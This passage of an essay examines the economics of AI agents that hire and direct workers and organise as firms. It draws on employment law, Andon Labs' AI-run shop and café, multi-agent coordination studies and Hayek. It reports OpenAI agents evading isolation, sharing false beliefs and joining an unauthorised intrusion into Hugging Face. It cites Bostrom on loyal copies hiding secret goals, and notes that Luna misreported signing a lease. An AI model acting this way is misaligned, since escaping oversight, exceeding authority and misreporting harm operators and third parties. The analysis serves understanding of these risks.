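Ride-hailing companies were directing people through software well before AI agents could hire anyone. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered whether two London drivers were "workers". This British legal category covers employees and some self-employed people, and gives them rights such as the minimum wage and paid leave. It excludes people serving the clients or customers of their own business, such as Alchian and Demsetz's grocer.

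Uber argued that it supplied technology and acted as the drivers' booking agent. On its account each driver made a contract with the passenger, and Uber deducted a service fee, 20 per cent in these cases. Drivers could work whenever they liked and as little as they liked. The court unanimously rejected this. It held that a court should not start from the written agreements, because the law exists to protect people in a subordinate and dependent position, and the stronger side usually writes the contract. The judgment emphasised five findings about how the work was actually done:

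- Uber set the maximum fare, and so the drivers' pay.
- Uber imposed the contract terms, and drivers had no say in them.
- If a driver declined or cancelled too many trips, the app logged the driver off for ten minutes.
- Passengers rated each driver from 1 to 5. A driver whose average stayed too low received warnings and eventually lost access to the app.
- Uber restricted contact between drivers and passengers, and took active steps to stop any relationship from continuing after the ride.

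The penalty for refusing trips was small, since a ten-minute log-off costs a driver earning £15 an hour £2.50. The restriction on contact with passengers probably matters more to an economist. Drivers supplied their own cars, but they could not build up a list of regular customers, which is the asset that made Grossman and Hart's insurance agent independent. The court similarly found that drivers had little or no ability to earn more through professional or entrepreneurial skill, and in practice they could earn more only by working longer hours.

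The judgment covers drivers' outside options in less detail. Uber had argued that drivers who were logged on could also make themselves available to rival companies. According to *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, Uber offered no evidence for this, and the court considered the option largely theoretical. If rivals had offered plenty of trips, drivers could have left Uber easily even though it tightly controlled their rides. A worker can therefore be legally subordinate without being economically dependent, although the two often occur together.

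Legal status can also change while the work stays the same. According to Engadget's *UK Supreme Court rules that Uber should treat drivers as workers*, a California court ruling and a state law gave drivers better protection, but Proposition 22, a ballot measure backed by $220 million of advertising, undid both.

### The European presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is meant to settle such cases without a long lawsuit for each platform. The EU expects it to improve protection for more than 28 million people who work through platforms, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on German policy. If the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This could be important because the platform usually has the records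 of how its software assigned and priced each job. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status*, an entry written before the implementation deadline despite its title, says that authorities can also trigger the presumption on their own initiative. That helps people who depend too heavily on a platform to risk suing it.

The Directive does not define in detail which facts count as control. Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, another law firm's account, explains that governments could not agree on EU-wide criteria and left most of the detail to each member state. Two couriers doing identical work in different countries could therefore still have different employment status.

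A second set of rules covers automated management. According to Employsome, a commercial guide to the Directive, these rules ban the processing of certain personal data and require human oversight. Article 10 also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account. An orchestrator could still assign and price the work, but it couldn't exclude anyone by itself.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and many seem likely to be late. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow. The Czech government had published a draft, but expected its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany had no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform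 Work Directive* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government to produce one on 25 September. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* (undated) reports that Hungary had taken no steps.

The Directive may also exclude many of the people AI systems direct. It applies to digital labour platforms, which organise individuals' work at a customer's request. A publisher that sells a van report probably isn't such a platform, even if software instructs everybody who works on the report.

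### Shops and cafés with an AI manager

The startup Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it judged its agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves and reported that none had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. In April 2026 it nevertheless opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge.

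*AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* (NBC News Clone), a copy of an NBC News report, gives the fullest account of how the shop was set up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how, in August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

| Matter | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Wrote the advertisement, set the pay, interviewed about 20 of more than 100 applicants, and chose two | Instructed Luna to hire someone; Andon Labs became the legal employer |
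| Stock | Chose the goods, haggled with suppliers and set the prices | Approved significant purchases and set a limit of about $100,000 |
| Premises | Ordered internet, waste collection and a security system, and found a mural painter | Signed the three-year lease |
| Supervision | Noticed an employee using a phone in a security camera image, and tightened the staff handbook | No reported approval beforehand |
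| Dismissal | Recommended it after human prompting | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still suitable for the job. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to think harder about the employee's suitability. In a post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company admitted, "we had to remind her to act".

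The dismissal is weak evidence that an AI can decide alone to fire someone, since two rounds of questions from its operator may have led it to that decision. It is better evidence of how limited human review can be. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Andon Labs would have stepped in only if the decision had been illegal or unethical. A reviewer who applies that standard approves nearly everything, so the agent keeps most of the practical authority. Such review could probably satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision while changing few of the agent's decisions.

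Luna also gave instructions to people who were supposed to supervise it. It booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday, then asked its main contact at Andon Labs to be there. In *On Running a Real Business*, a page it wrote, Luna claims that nobody gave prior approval for its orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to staff schedules. That may be true, but Luna also told NBC that it had signed the lease, when a person had signed it, so logs would be better evidence than its own account.

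The shop has not been a commercial success so far. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on similar lines, with an agent called Mona. A member of its staff told Euronews (2026) that Mona had applied for the permits, advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed them by phone. In Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the café also passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report republished by Nova News, says that the pay was good and that Andon Labs would have intervened if Mona had offered too little, but that Mona sent messages at night and forgot holiday requests.

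Mona's staff could evidently contradict it. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The baristas told it the eggs would probably explode. They later displayed Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see it. They would probably have been more careful if they had expected Mona to punish them for disagreeing. Willison objects that Mona's mistakes also wasted the time of suppliers and the police, who had never agreed to take part in the experiment.

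### People for rent

On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, AI agents hire them for tasks such as deliveries or taking photographs, and they are paid in cryptocurrency when the job is done, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*. The site has no manager like Luna or Mona. The agent usually works for a company or a developer, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn't Ready* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who signed up to see the site as a worker would. By then the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups.

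The number of sign-ups on RentAHuman is a poor measure of how much work people get there. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for jobs on the site for two days and earned nothing. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder claims 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks of launch, or 4 cents per user per month. Workers' total earnings may have been higher than the platform's revenue, but few of those users can have earned a living there.

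It is also unclear how often an AI is doing the hiring. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks and found that 99 (32.7 per cent) had come through channels meant for software. Even among these, a person may have chosen some of the tasks and used a program only to post them.

RentAHuman's workers look independent on the first of the Supreme Court's five findings, because they set their own rates, which Uber's drivers could not do. But the right to set a rate is worth little to someone competing with hundreds of thousands of others for a few jobs.

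### A verdict on helper D

D also looks independent by the employment tests, provided she quotes her own fee and decides whom to call and what to write. She can turn down a month's work and lose only that month's fee. Nobody rates her after each chapter, and she can sell forecasts to other publishers. The orchestrator gives her instructions and a deadline, as any customer would. She rarely speaks to a human at the company, but this doesn't affect her status because the company is still the other party to her contract.

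The economic tests lead to the same answer as long as she has other buyers. Suppose the orchestrator asks her to name a confidential source, which would damage her reputation by the equivalent of $1,000 a month. If refusing ended the arrangement, she would lose $500 a month, as in the first row of the table. She should refuse, so D is separate.

Now suppose other publishers stop buying forecasts from freelancers. D keeps her contacts and all her legal freedom, but her best alternative is occasional work worth $400 a month. Her position is the same as in the second row, though the operator has taken nothing from her. Refusing would cost her $1,300 a month, so she is better off naming the source. By the economic test, the orchestrator has absorbed her. A British tribunal might take her dependence into account, but she would struggle to show the kind of control that Uber had over its drivers.

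Some countries give economically dependent self-employed people a separate legal status. Spanish law does this for those who earn at least 75 per cent of their income from one client. The client has to compensate them if it ends the contract without good reason. Under such a rule, D would lose less money by refusing, and she would still not be an employee.

The tests can also give conflicting results in the other direction. The staff of Andon Market are legally employees, and Andon Labs guarantees their pay and promises that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. They are inside Andon Labs' organisation, but Luna may have less power over them than the van report's orchestrator has over a freelancer with no other client.

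Even when D is dependent, she differs from helper C, whose notes are useful mainly to one customer. Any publisher that wanted a forecast would value D's contacts and judgement. If one new buyer appeared, she could refuse again the next day.

### Whether AI tools give workers more alternatives

AI could also provide those buyers. D might use agents of her own to find clients abroad, translate her chapters, or compile the tables she once needed a publisher for. She could even sell a small van report herself. Suppose such tools raise her best alternative from $2,000 to $2,400. They would probably also help the operator get a passable chapter from a less experienced analyst, so suppose the operator's alternative becomes worth $400. The two changes offset each other and her fee stays at $2,500, but she would now lose only $100 a month by leaving. Studies of AI and pay could easily miss this gain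 in independence, because her pay hasn't changed.

The result is worse for her if other publishers use the same tools to do without analysts, because she then has fewer alternatives. Physical work may be safer for a while. Petersson expects AI systems to be "bottlenecked by physical labour", and if he is right, many orchestrators could bid for the same people. That would help workers only if the orchestrators were separate bidders. A shop assistant who loses her job gains little from ten other shops on the street if one company's agent hires for all of them and keeps a record of why she was dismissed.

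## What limits the size of an organisation of AI agents

An agent that hires for ten shops still has to get ten sets of staff to do what it wants. Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) argues that this difficulty stops firms from growing, and models it with simple mathematics. The head of a firm tells her subordinates what she wants, they tell theirs, and so on down to the workers who make the product. Each layer passes on only part of her intention, because people misunderstand, leave things out or pursue their own aims. Economists call this *control loss*.

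If an organisation has four layers below its head and everyone above the bottom layer has five subordinates, the bottom layer contains 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, workers. If each layer carries out or passes on 90 per cent of the intention it receives from the layer above, about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) of the head's intention is carried out at the bottom. The 625 workers then achieve as much as 410 who did exactly what the head wanted. At 99 per cent a layer, they achieve as much as about 600.

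The loss also determines how many layers are worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a perfectly directed worker produces goods worth $200 a day, and that each person in the firm, managers included, costs $100 a day. If 90 per cent of the value of a worker's output survives each layer, the firm with four layers makes a profit of about $3,900 a day. A fifth layer would increase the staff from 781 to 3,906 and turn the profit into a loss of about $21,500 a day.

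| Share of the intention that each layer passes on | Effective number out of 625 | Most profitable number of layers | Workers in the bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 410 | 4 | 625 |
| 95% | 509 | 8 | 390,625 |
| 99% | 600 | 46 | About 10³² |

No firm could hire as many workers as the last row implies, or sell what they made at the same price, but the row shows how sensitive the limit is to how well instructions are passed on. A modest improvement raises the output of a given workforce by less than half, yet it can remove the ceiling on the size of the firm. An orchestrator may also need fewer layers. If it can direct 25 agents at once, and each of them can do the same, it reaches 625 agents in two layers, with an effective number of 506 even at 90 per cent a layer.

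Conflicting aims and lost information both cause loss at each layer. Copying a model affects them differently, so whether AI agents would reduce the loss depends on its cause.

### Copies that share one aim

Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would largely remove the conflicts of values that limit a company's size. Companies already have reasons to grow, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but they stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. If all the workers were copies of one system, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of differing values, such as monitoring staff and rewarding the wrong behaviour. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency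 grounds alone, why copies of one system shouldn't run the whole economy.

Some of these costs arise because people with different interests can't rely on each other to tell the truth. In Dai's example, a monopolist wants to charge each buyer slightly less than the product is worth to them. Buyers have a reason to understate this value, so the monopolist guesses, sets one price, and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. In the van report, the owner of helper B, the rented extraction agent, has a similar reason to hide the lowest fee it would accept, whereas a copy of the orchestrator has no fee to protect.

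Replying to Dai, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for systems that reliably do what a particular person wants, but thought it left out the effort of moving information around. In the large companies where he had worked, his own aims had not conflicted with the company's, but the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Perfectly loyal agents could have the same problem. If the plan for the van report runs to 50,000 words, thirty copies must read 1.5 million words in total for each to know all of it. If each reads a 2,000-word summary instead, the summary may omit something that one chapter needs.

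Dai answered that a large company doesn't have to share its whole plan. The economist Robin Hanson has described a company whose divisions operate like separate firms, while a chief executive looks for occasional gains from coordinating them. If its managers are loyal, such a company should do at least as well as its divisions would as independent firms. Shah objected that competition reveals which firms are bad at their jobs, and that a division with no outside rival doesn't face competition. Dai pointed out that the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close any division that loses money. That works if the company can buy the same service elsewhere, but Shah had imagined each division becoming a monopoly in its field.

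Shah eventually agreed that conflicts of interest are probably a bigger problem than the others. Dai was still not certain, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values may coordinate badly, without explaining what else makes coordination hard.

The argument also depends on the workers being copies. Shah noted that it fails for a collection of specialised AI services, each trained for a different task, because their aims could conflict as people's do. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect general systems to drive out collections of specialists. Human organisations have to trade skill against shared aims, because the best person for each job has her own values. Dai expected copies of one system to avoid this trade-off, since they could specialise after copying and keep the same aims. On this view, an orchestrator would do better to train one of its own copies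 to extract tables than to rent B, provided the training does not change the copy's aims.

Hadfield and Koh suspect that the usual limits on a firm's size are human ones. They also give a reason why an organisation of agents might benefit more from growth than a human one does. Agents produce data as they work, and developers can use it to improve every copy, whereas an experienced manager has to teach her successors one by one. If the data from each job improves all the copies, the largest firm improves fastest.

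They also identify limits that copying may make worse. People may find agents harder to supervise than other people, partly because agents could cheat in ways that humans can't detect. Copies also share mistakes, which limits what a firm gains by adding more copies. Suppose the orchestrator asks 100 copies to forecast next year's van sales and averages their answers. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.5, the average is about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) is 1.98. Even with a million copies, the equivalent number of independent forecasters would stay below 2. One outside analyst, such as helper D, could improve the forecast more than the last 99 copies did.

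### A model of competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, put the question of size into a formal model. They distinguish *competence*, which is how well agents do particular tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well agents work together. In their main example, each member of a firm with *m* members produces

*L* × e^(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* ÷ (1 + *m*)

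where *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its members' average coordination. The part with φ represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly in a small firm and then level off. The next part represents what members gain by building on each other's work. Dividing by 1 + *m* reflects the fact that each member has to spread attention over more colleagues.

The best size is the one with the highest output per member. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. One more member then adds φ/(1 + *m*)² through the division of work and takes away (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*) through the strain of coordination. The two are equal when 1 + *m* = φ/(1 − *y*), so the best size is

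*m*\* = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1.

With φ = 1.75 and *y* = 0.75, the best size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1, or 6. In the example, twelve programmers produce 59.5 units as two firms of six but 57.2 as one firm of twelve. The best size does not depend on *L*. Doubling everyone's competence would double the output of both arrangements, so the two firms of six would still produce more.

Better coordination instead raises the best size of a firm. Imas and colleagues add a person who is poor at both programming and writing but has a coordination score of 0.97. When she joins three programmers and three writers, the average coordination score rises to about 0.78 and the best size to seven. The firm's output rises from about 83 to 91, even though her technical skills alone would lower it. By the same arithmetic, AI might make firms smaller at first. If half of a firm's members are agents with a score of 0.6 and the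 other half are people with a score of 0.75, the average is 0.675 and the best size falls to about 4.4.

| Average coordination, *y* | Best size when φ = 1.75 |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Near 1, an improvement too small for most benchmarks to detect can multiply the best size by ten. At exactly 1, output per member keeps rising with size but approaches a ceiling of about 5.75 times *L*. Above 1, it rises without limit. Imas and colleagues call agents above this threshold *supercooperative*.

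Total output in a very large firm grows roughly in proportion to *m* raised to the power *y*. Williamson's firm with 625 workers and an effective number of 410 has an exponent of about 0.93. With 99 per cent obedience at each layer, the exponent is 0.994, and with 100 per cent it is exactly 1. Obedience can't raise it further, because perfect obedience only gets the full value out of every worker. The loyalty that Dai described could therefore bring a firm of copies up to the threshold. To cross it, the agents would also have to make each other more productive as their number grew, perhaps by sharing each discovery at once. Fixed costs and other ordinary economies of scale, on which Dai also relied, could have a similar effect.

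Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the market. Imas and colleagues compare a *deep* market, where buyers take any quantity at a price of 0.3, with a *niche* market, where the price falls as sales rise and reaches zero at 200 units. Running one copy costs 1. Suppose the copies have a competence of 3 and a coordination score of 1.05. Nine of them produce about 16 units each, at a cost of 0.061 a unit. The cost per unit falls to 0.041 with a thousand copies and to 0.029 with a million. In the deep market the largest firm can always undercut the others, so one giant firm ends up doing all the production.

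In the niche market, those nine copies make about 150 units, and buyers will take that many only at a price of 0.075. Twelve copies would make more than buyers would take for free. The AI firm never gets large enough to benefit much from its advantage, which leaves room for human firms. A human firm of seven with a good mix of skills makes 13 units per member. If its members work for 0.25 each, which is what they can earn elsewhere in the example, a unit costs only 0.019.

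Firms may later shrink again. If the coordination score rises from 1.05 to 1.5, making 150 units takes about five copies instead of nine. Once buyers want little more of a product, better coordination reduces the number of agents a firm needs, even if its output still rises slightly. Measured in copies, the organisation would then get smaller while its market share stayed the same.

Imas and colleagues emphasise that these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They admit that the example's formula is somewhat ad hoc, although their general results hold for a wider class of formulas. They also name obstacles that would probably prevent a single giant firm in practice, including regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers. Two further assumptions seem doubtful. The model lets a firm rent a billion copies at the same price per copy as one, although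 a firm that size would probably drive up the price of processors. It also gives an agent the same coordination score in a team of ten as in a team of ten million, but an experiment with small teams could not establish that the large firm would work.

### How well teams of agents work today

In measurements so far, AI agents have been well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues report that early experiments by Ord in 2026 found exponents between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the number of agents would raise their output by 39 to 60 per cent. If φ were 1.75, the formula would give a best size of two to five copies, but nobody has measured φ for real agents.

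The exponent leaves out the value of speed. Suppose one agent needs 100 hours for a job. At an exponent of 0.58, the middle of Ord's range, 100 agents would finish it in about seven hours. They would use seven times as much computing, but a customer with a deadline the next morning might pay the extra cost.

Earlier work helps explain why the returns are low. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied six systems running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The systems failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different sets of tasks, and they don't show how often a single agent would have failed. Only about 37 per cent of the classified failures came from misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring another's information.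 The rest came from poor system design or inadequate checking of the results.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so that the systems differed mainly in how their agents were organised. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

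| Task | Worst form of team, compared with one agent | Best form of team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can examine different sources at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and a second to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

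Kim and colleagues attribute much of the overhead to lost information. A single agent can see its whole history, while the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages. This is close to the problem Shah had in mind, though it occurs even when the agents have no careers to protect. The overhead, relative to one agent's work, was 285 per cent for a team under an orchestrator and 515 per cent if the team's members also wrote to each other.

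An orchestrator did help to contain mistakes. The reported growth in errors was 17.2 times in teams whose members never checked each other's work, and 4.4 times in teams under an orchestrator. These widely repeated figures estimate, from records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They are easily mistaken for increases in the share of tasks that ended in failure, which rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

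Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than 45 per cent of a set of tasks. This fits poorly with the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, in which competence has no effect on the best size. If the finding holds more generally, organisations of agents would shrink as the agents became more competent. Part of the effect may come from the scoring, since an agent that already succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks has little room to improve. The experiments also used a fixed budget, so they test whether to divide a given amount of computing among several agents, whereas a growing firm can buy more.

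More recent evidence suggests that better models have not removed the problem. A 2026 paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna is named after the Ringelmann effect, in which people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. According to Imas and colleagues, that paper and Ord's work suggest that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs at the frontier, and attributed most of them to single agents working for longer. It is hard to train agents to cooperate because they readily settle into working independently, which is easier to learn than dividing up a job.

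*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that the agents' initial errors mattered less than their failure to repair, check and agree on their answers. About 43 per cent of the runs involved a failure of the moderator or the hierarchy. Teams of seven were especially likely to include members who contributed little. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often teams fail. Williamson's arithmetic leaves out the kind of repair these agents were bad at, and treats whatever a layer loses as permanently lost. If each layer asked questions and recovered half of what it had lost, the share it passed on would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, and the effective number of the 625 workers would rise from 410 to 509.

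Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than other start-ups of the same age and have flatter hierarchies. This fits their prediction that firms will be smaller as long as agents coordinate poorly. But a start-up with 15 employees and 200 agents is not obviously smaller than one with 20 employees and no agents. Imas and colleagues recommend that statisticians count both employees and agents, which existing surveys of firms rarely do.

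### Obedience inside the boundary

Poor coordination wastes effort, but agents that coordinate fairly well can also fail their operator, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on roughly 1,200 agents that it believed were isolated from each other. According to the investigations that Imas and colleagues cite, the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged about 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how OpenAI was scoring them. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

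These agents were inside OpenAI by every test of a firm's boundary. The company owned their models, controlled the computers they ran on and could delete any of them. None had another customer or an owner of its own. Like helper A's copies, they had no outside option to lose. Although they couldn't refuse or leave, they did something nobody had asked for, by a route OpenAI didn't know was open. The company had formal authority over all of them but lacked real authority over what most of them did.

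Imas and colleagues treat the episode as a sign that agents still coordinate badly, since the agents organised themselves around a false belief and neglected the job they had. That is a fair reading, but hundreds of agents also agreed on a joint plan and carried it out. A single score for coordination can't describe both facts. An operator needs to know how well its agents work together and whose purposes they serve when they do. Training agents to coordinate better could increase the damage done by agents that serve the wrong purposes.

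Williamson's model also doesn't allow for agents that do harm, because it counts lost effort as zero rather than negative. Suppose an organisation has 1,200 agents and 700 of them work against it, each doing as much harm as an obedient agent does good. Its effective number of agents is 500 − 700, or −200, so it would be better off with none.

The loyalty that makes large organisations of copies look attractive can also make their misconduct harder to discover. In a passage that one of Dai's readers quoted, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could pursue secret goals for a long time, since it would have no disgruntled employees whom a rival could bribe into informing. A human conspiracy of 700 people would be hard to keep quiet because some of them would probably object, or want something that an investigator could offer. If copies share a mistaken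 aim, there may be no copy willing to inform on the others, and the operator has to find out by watching what they do.

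## What happens when local knowledge can be copied to the centre

An operator that watches its agents closely also collects a record of how they work. If the record is good enough, the operator may be able to do the work without them.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic argument that local knowledge can seldom be passed to the centre. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had claimed that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. Hayek replied that nobody could give the board that information, because much of what matters in business is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and somebody in a factory knows which machine is idle. A planning board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even when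 those differences matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the decision should stay with the "man on the spot".

That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough of it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. The choice between central and local planning therefore depended on whether it was easier to bring everyone's knowledge to the centre or to send each person the little extra he needs, and AI could make both easier.

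The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 column carried by Khaleej Times, took Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge. Part of Hayek's argument was that central planners rely on statistics, which leave out local detail. That part is weaker now, because a language model can read ten thousand individual delivery notes without averaging them. His argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody writes down, or that goes out of date before anyone at the centre could use it.

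### A headquarters and two managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) put Hayek's argument into the property-rights theory. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager can invest in learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and headquarters can invest too. Afterwards the three divide the gains by the Shapley value, which Zhang and Xu also used. It gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The two managers cannot make a deal without headquarters.

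Two numbers describe the business. The coordination gain, λ, is what a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés, divided by what it produces when headquarters directs only hers. Her local autonomy, α, is what her extra effort produces when she works alone, divided by what it produces when headquarters directs only her café. If α is 0.5, her extra effort produces half as much without headquarters as with it.

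Suppose first that headquarters can learn everything the managers know. In a third of the possible orders a manager joins last, and her effort then adds to the output of the whole chain, whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth of the orders she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half headquarters has not yet joined, so she has only what she can do alone. Let *v* be what one more unit of her effort produces with headquarters and one café. Leaving out the third that is the same in both cases, her reward for that unit is

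- λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and
- *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns her own.

Under central ownership she can do nothing alone, because she has no café, but headquarters brings both cafés to any deal with her. Multiplying both rewards by 6 and dividing by *v* shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. All the parties tend to invest too little, as in the earlier example of a developer and an operator. If λ exceeds 1 + 3α, central ownership therefore makes everyone invest more and creates more value.

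The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because below the threshold the managers invest less under central ownership, but headquarters may invest so much more that central ownership is still better. When α is zero, any coordination gain is enough.

Suppose that only the manager can use what she knows about her neighbourhood, and that a café is worthless without this knowledge. Headquarters may own both cafés, but when it deals with one manager it can use only her café, so λ drops out of her reward. Owning the cafés no longer gives headquarters an extra reason to invest, but it still takes away what a manager could do alone. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large the coordination gain. This is Hayek's conclusion, and it follows from Hart and Moore's argument that an asset should belong to the person who is indispensable to it.

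With invented figures of *v* = $6 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 2.5:

| Who owns the cafés | Can headquarters use the local knowledge without the manager? | Manager's reward for one more unit of effort, beyond the part that never changes |
|---|---|---|
| The managers | Yes or no | $2.50 |
| Headquarters | No | $1.00 |
| Headquarters | Yes, and λ = 2 | $2.00 |
| Headquarters | Yes, and λ = 3 | $3.00 |

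Making knowledge transferable does not by itself favour central ownership. At a coordination gain of 2, a manager would still invest more if she owned her café. As in Grossman and Hart's model, the parties always reach agreement, so the cafés are coordinated whoever owns them. The case for central ownership therefore depends only on what people invest before they agree.

### How much the centre can take in

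Headquarters may have access to every manager's knowledge and still be unable to use it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* units, of which headquarters can process only *K*. Under central ownership, only those *K* units yield the coordination gain. If the units are independent, all *N* managers keep their weaker but certain incentives. Adding up the managers' incentives in each case, and assuming that the units are alike, central ownership creates more value if

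λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten units and an α of 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.6. If headquarters can handle only five of the ten, the threshold doubles to about 3.2.

| Units | Units that headquarters can handle | Coordination gain needed when α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 |

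This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. It compares owning every unit with owning none, but a headquarters that could handle only five units would probably buy five and leave the others independent.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* quickly. By 2025 a model could read between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once, and search much larger collections. But a model can read a page without using it well, and an orchestrator with forty subcontractors has to work largely from their messages. Kim and colleagues found that such messages lost information in the teams they tested.

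### Copying a subcontractor

For an orchestrator, the local knowledge is whatever a subcontracted agent has learned or its owner has built into it. Helper B, the rented extraction agent, could earn nearly as much from other customers, so its α might be 0.9, which would make the two-unit threshold 3.7. Helper C's notes are of little use elsewhere, so its α might be 0.2 and the threshold 1.6. Nobody has measured these values for real agents, but the comparison suggests that an agent becomes a better candidate for central ownership as it specialises in one customer.

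The orchestrator could obtain this knowledge by reading an agent's logs or by training a model on the agent's output. If C has noted that one dealer's list prices are always too high, the orchestrator can add that note to the instructions it gives its own copies. For training, the operator already has every price list it sent to B and every table B sent back, and a year of these pairs may be enough to teach another model the job.

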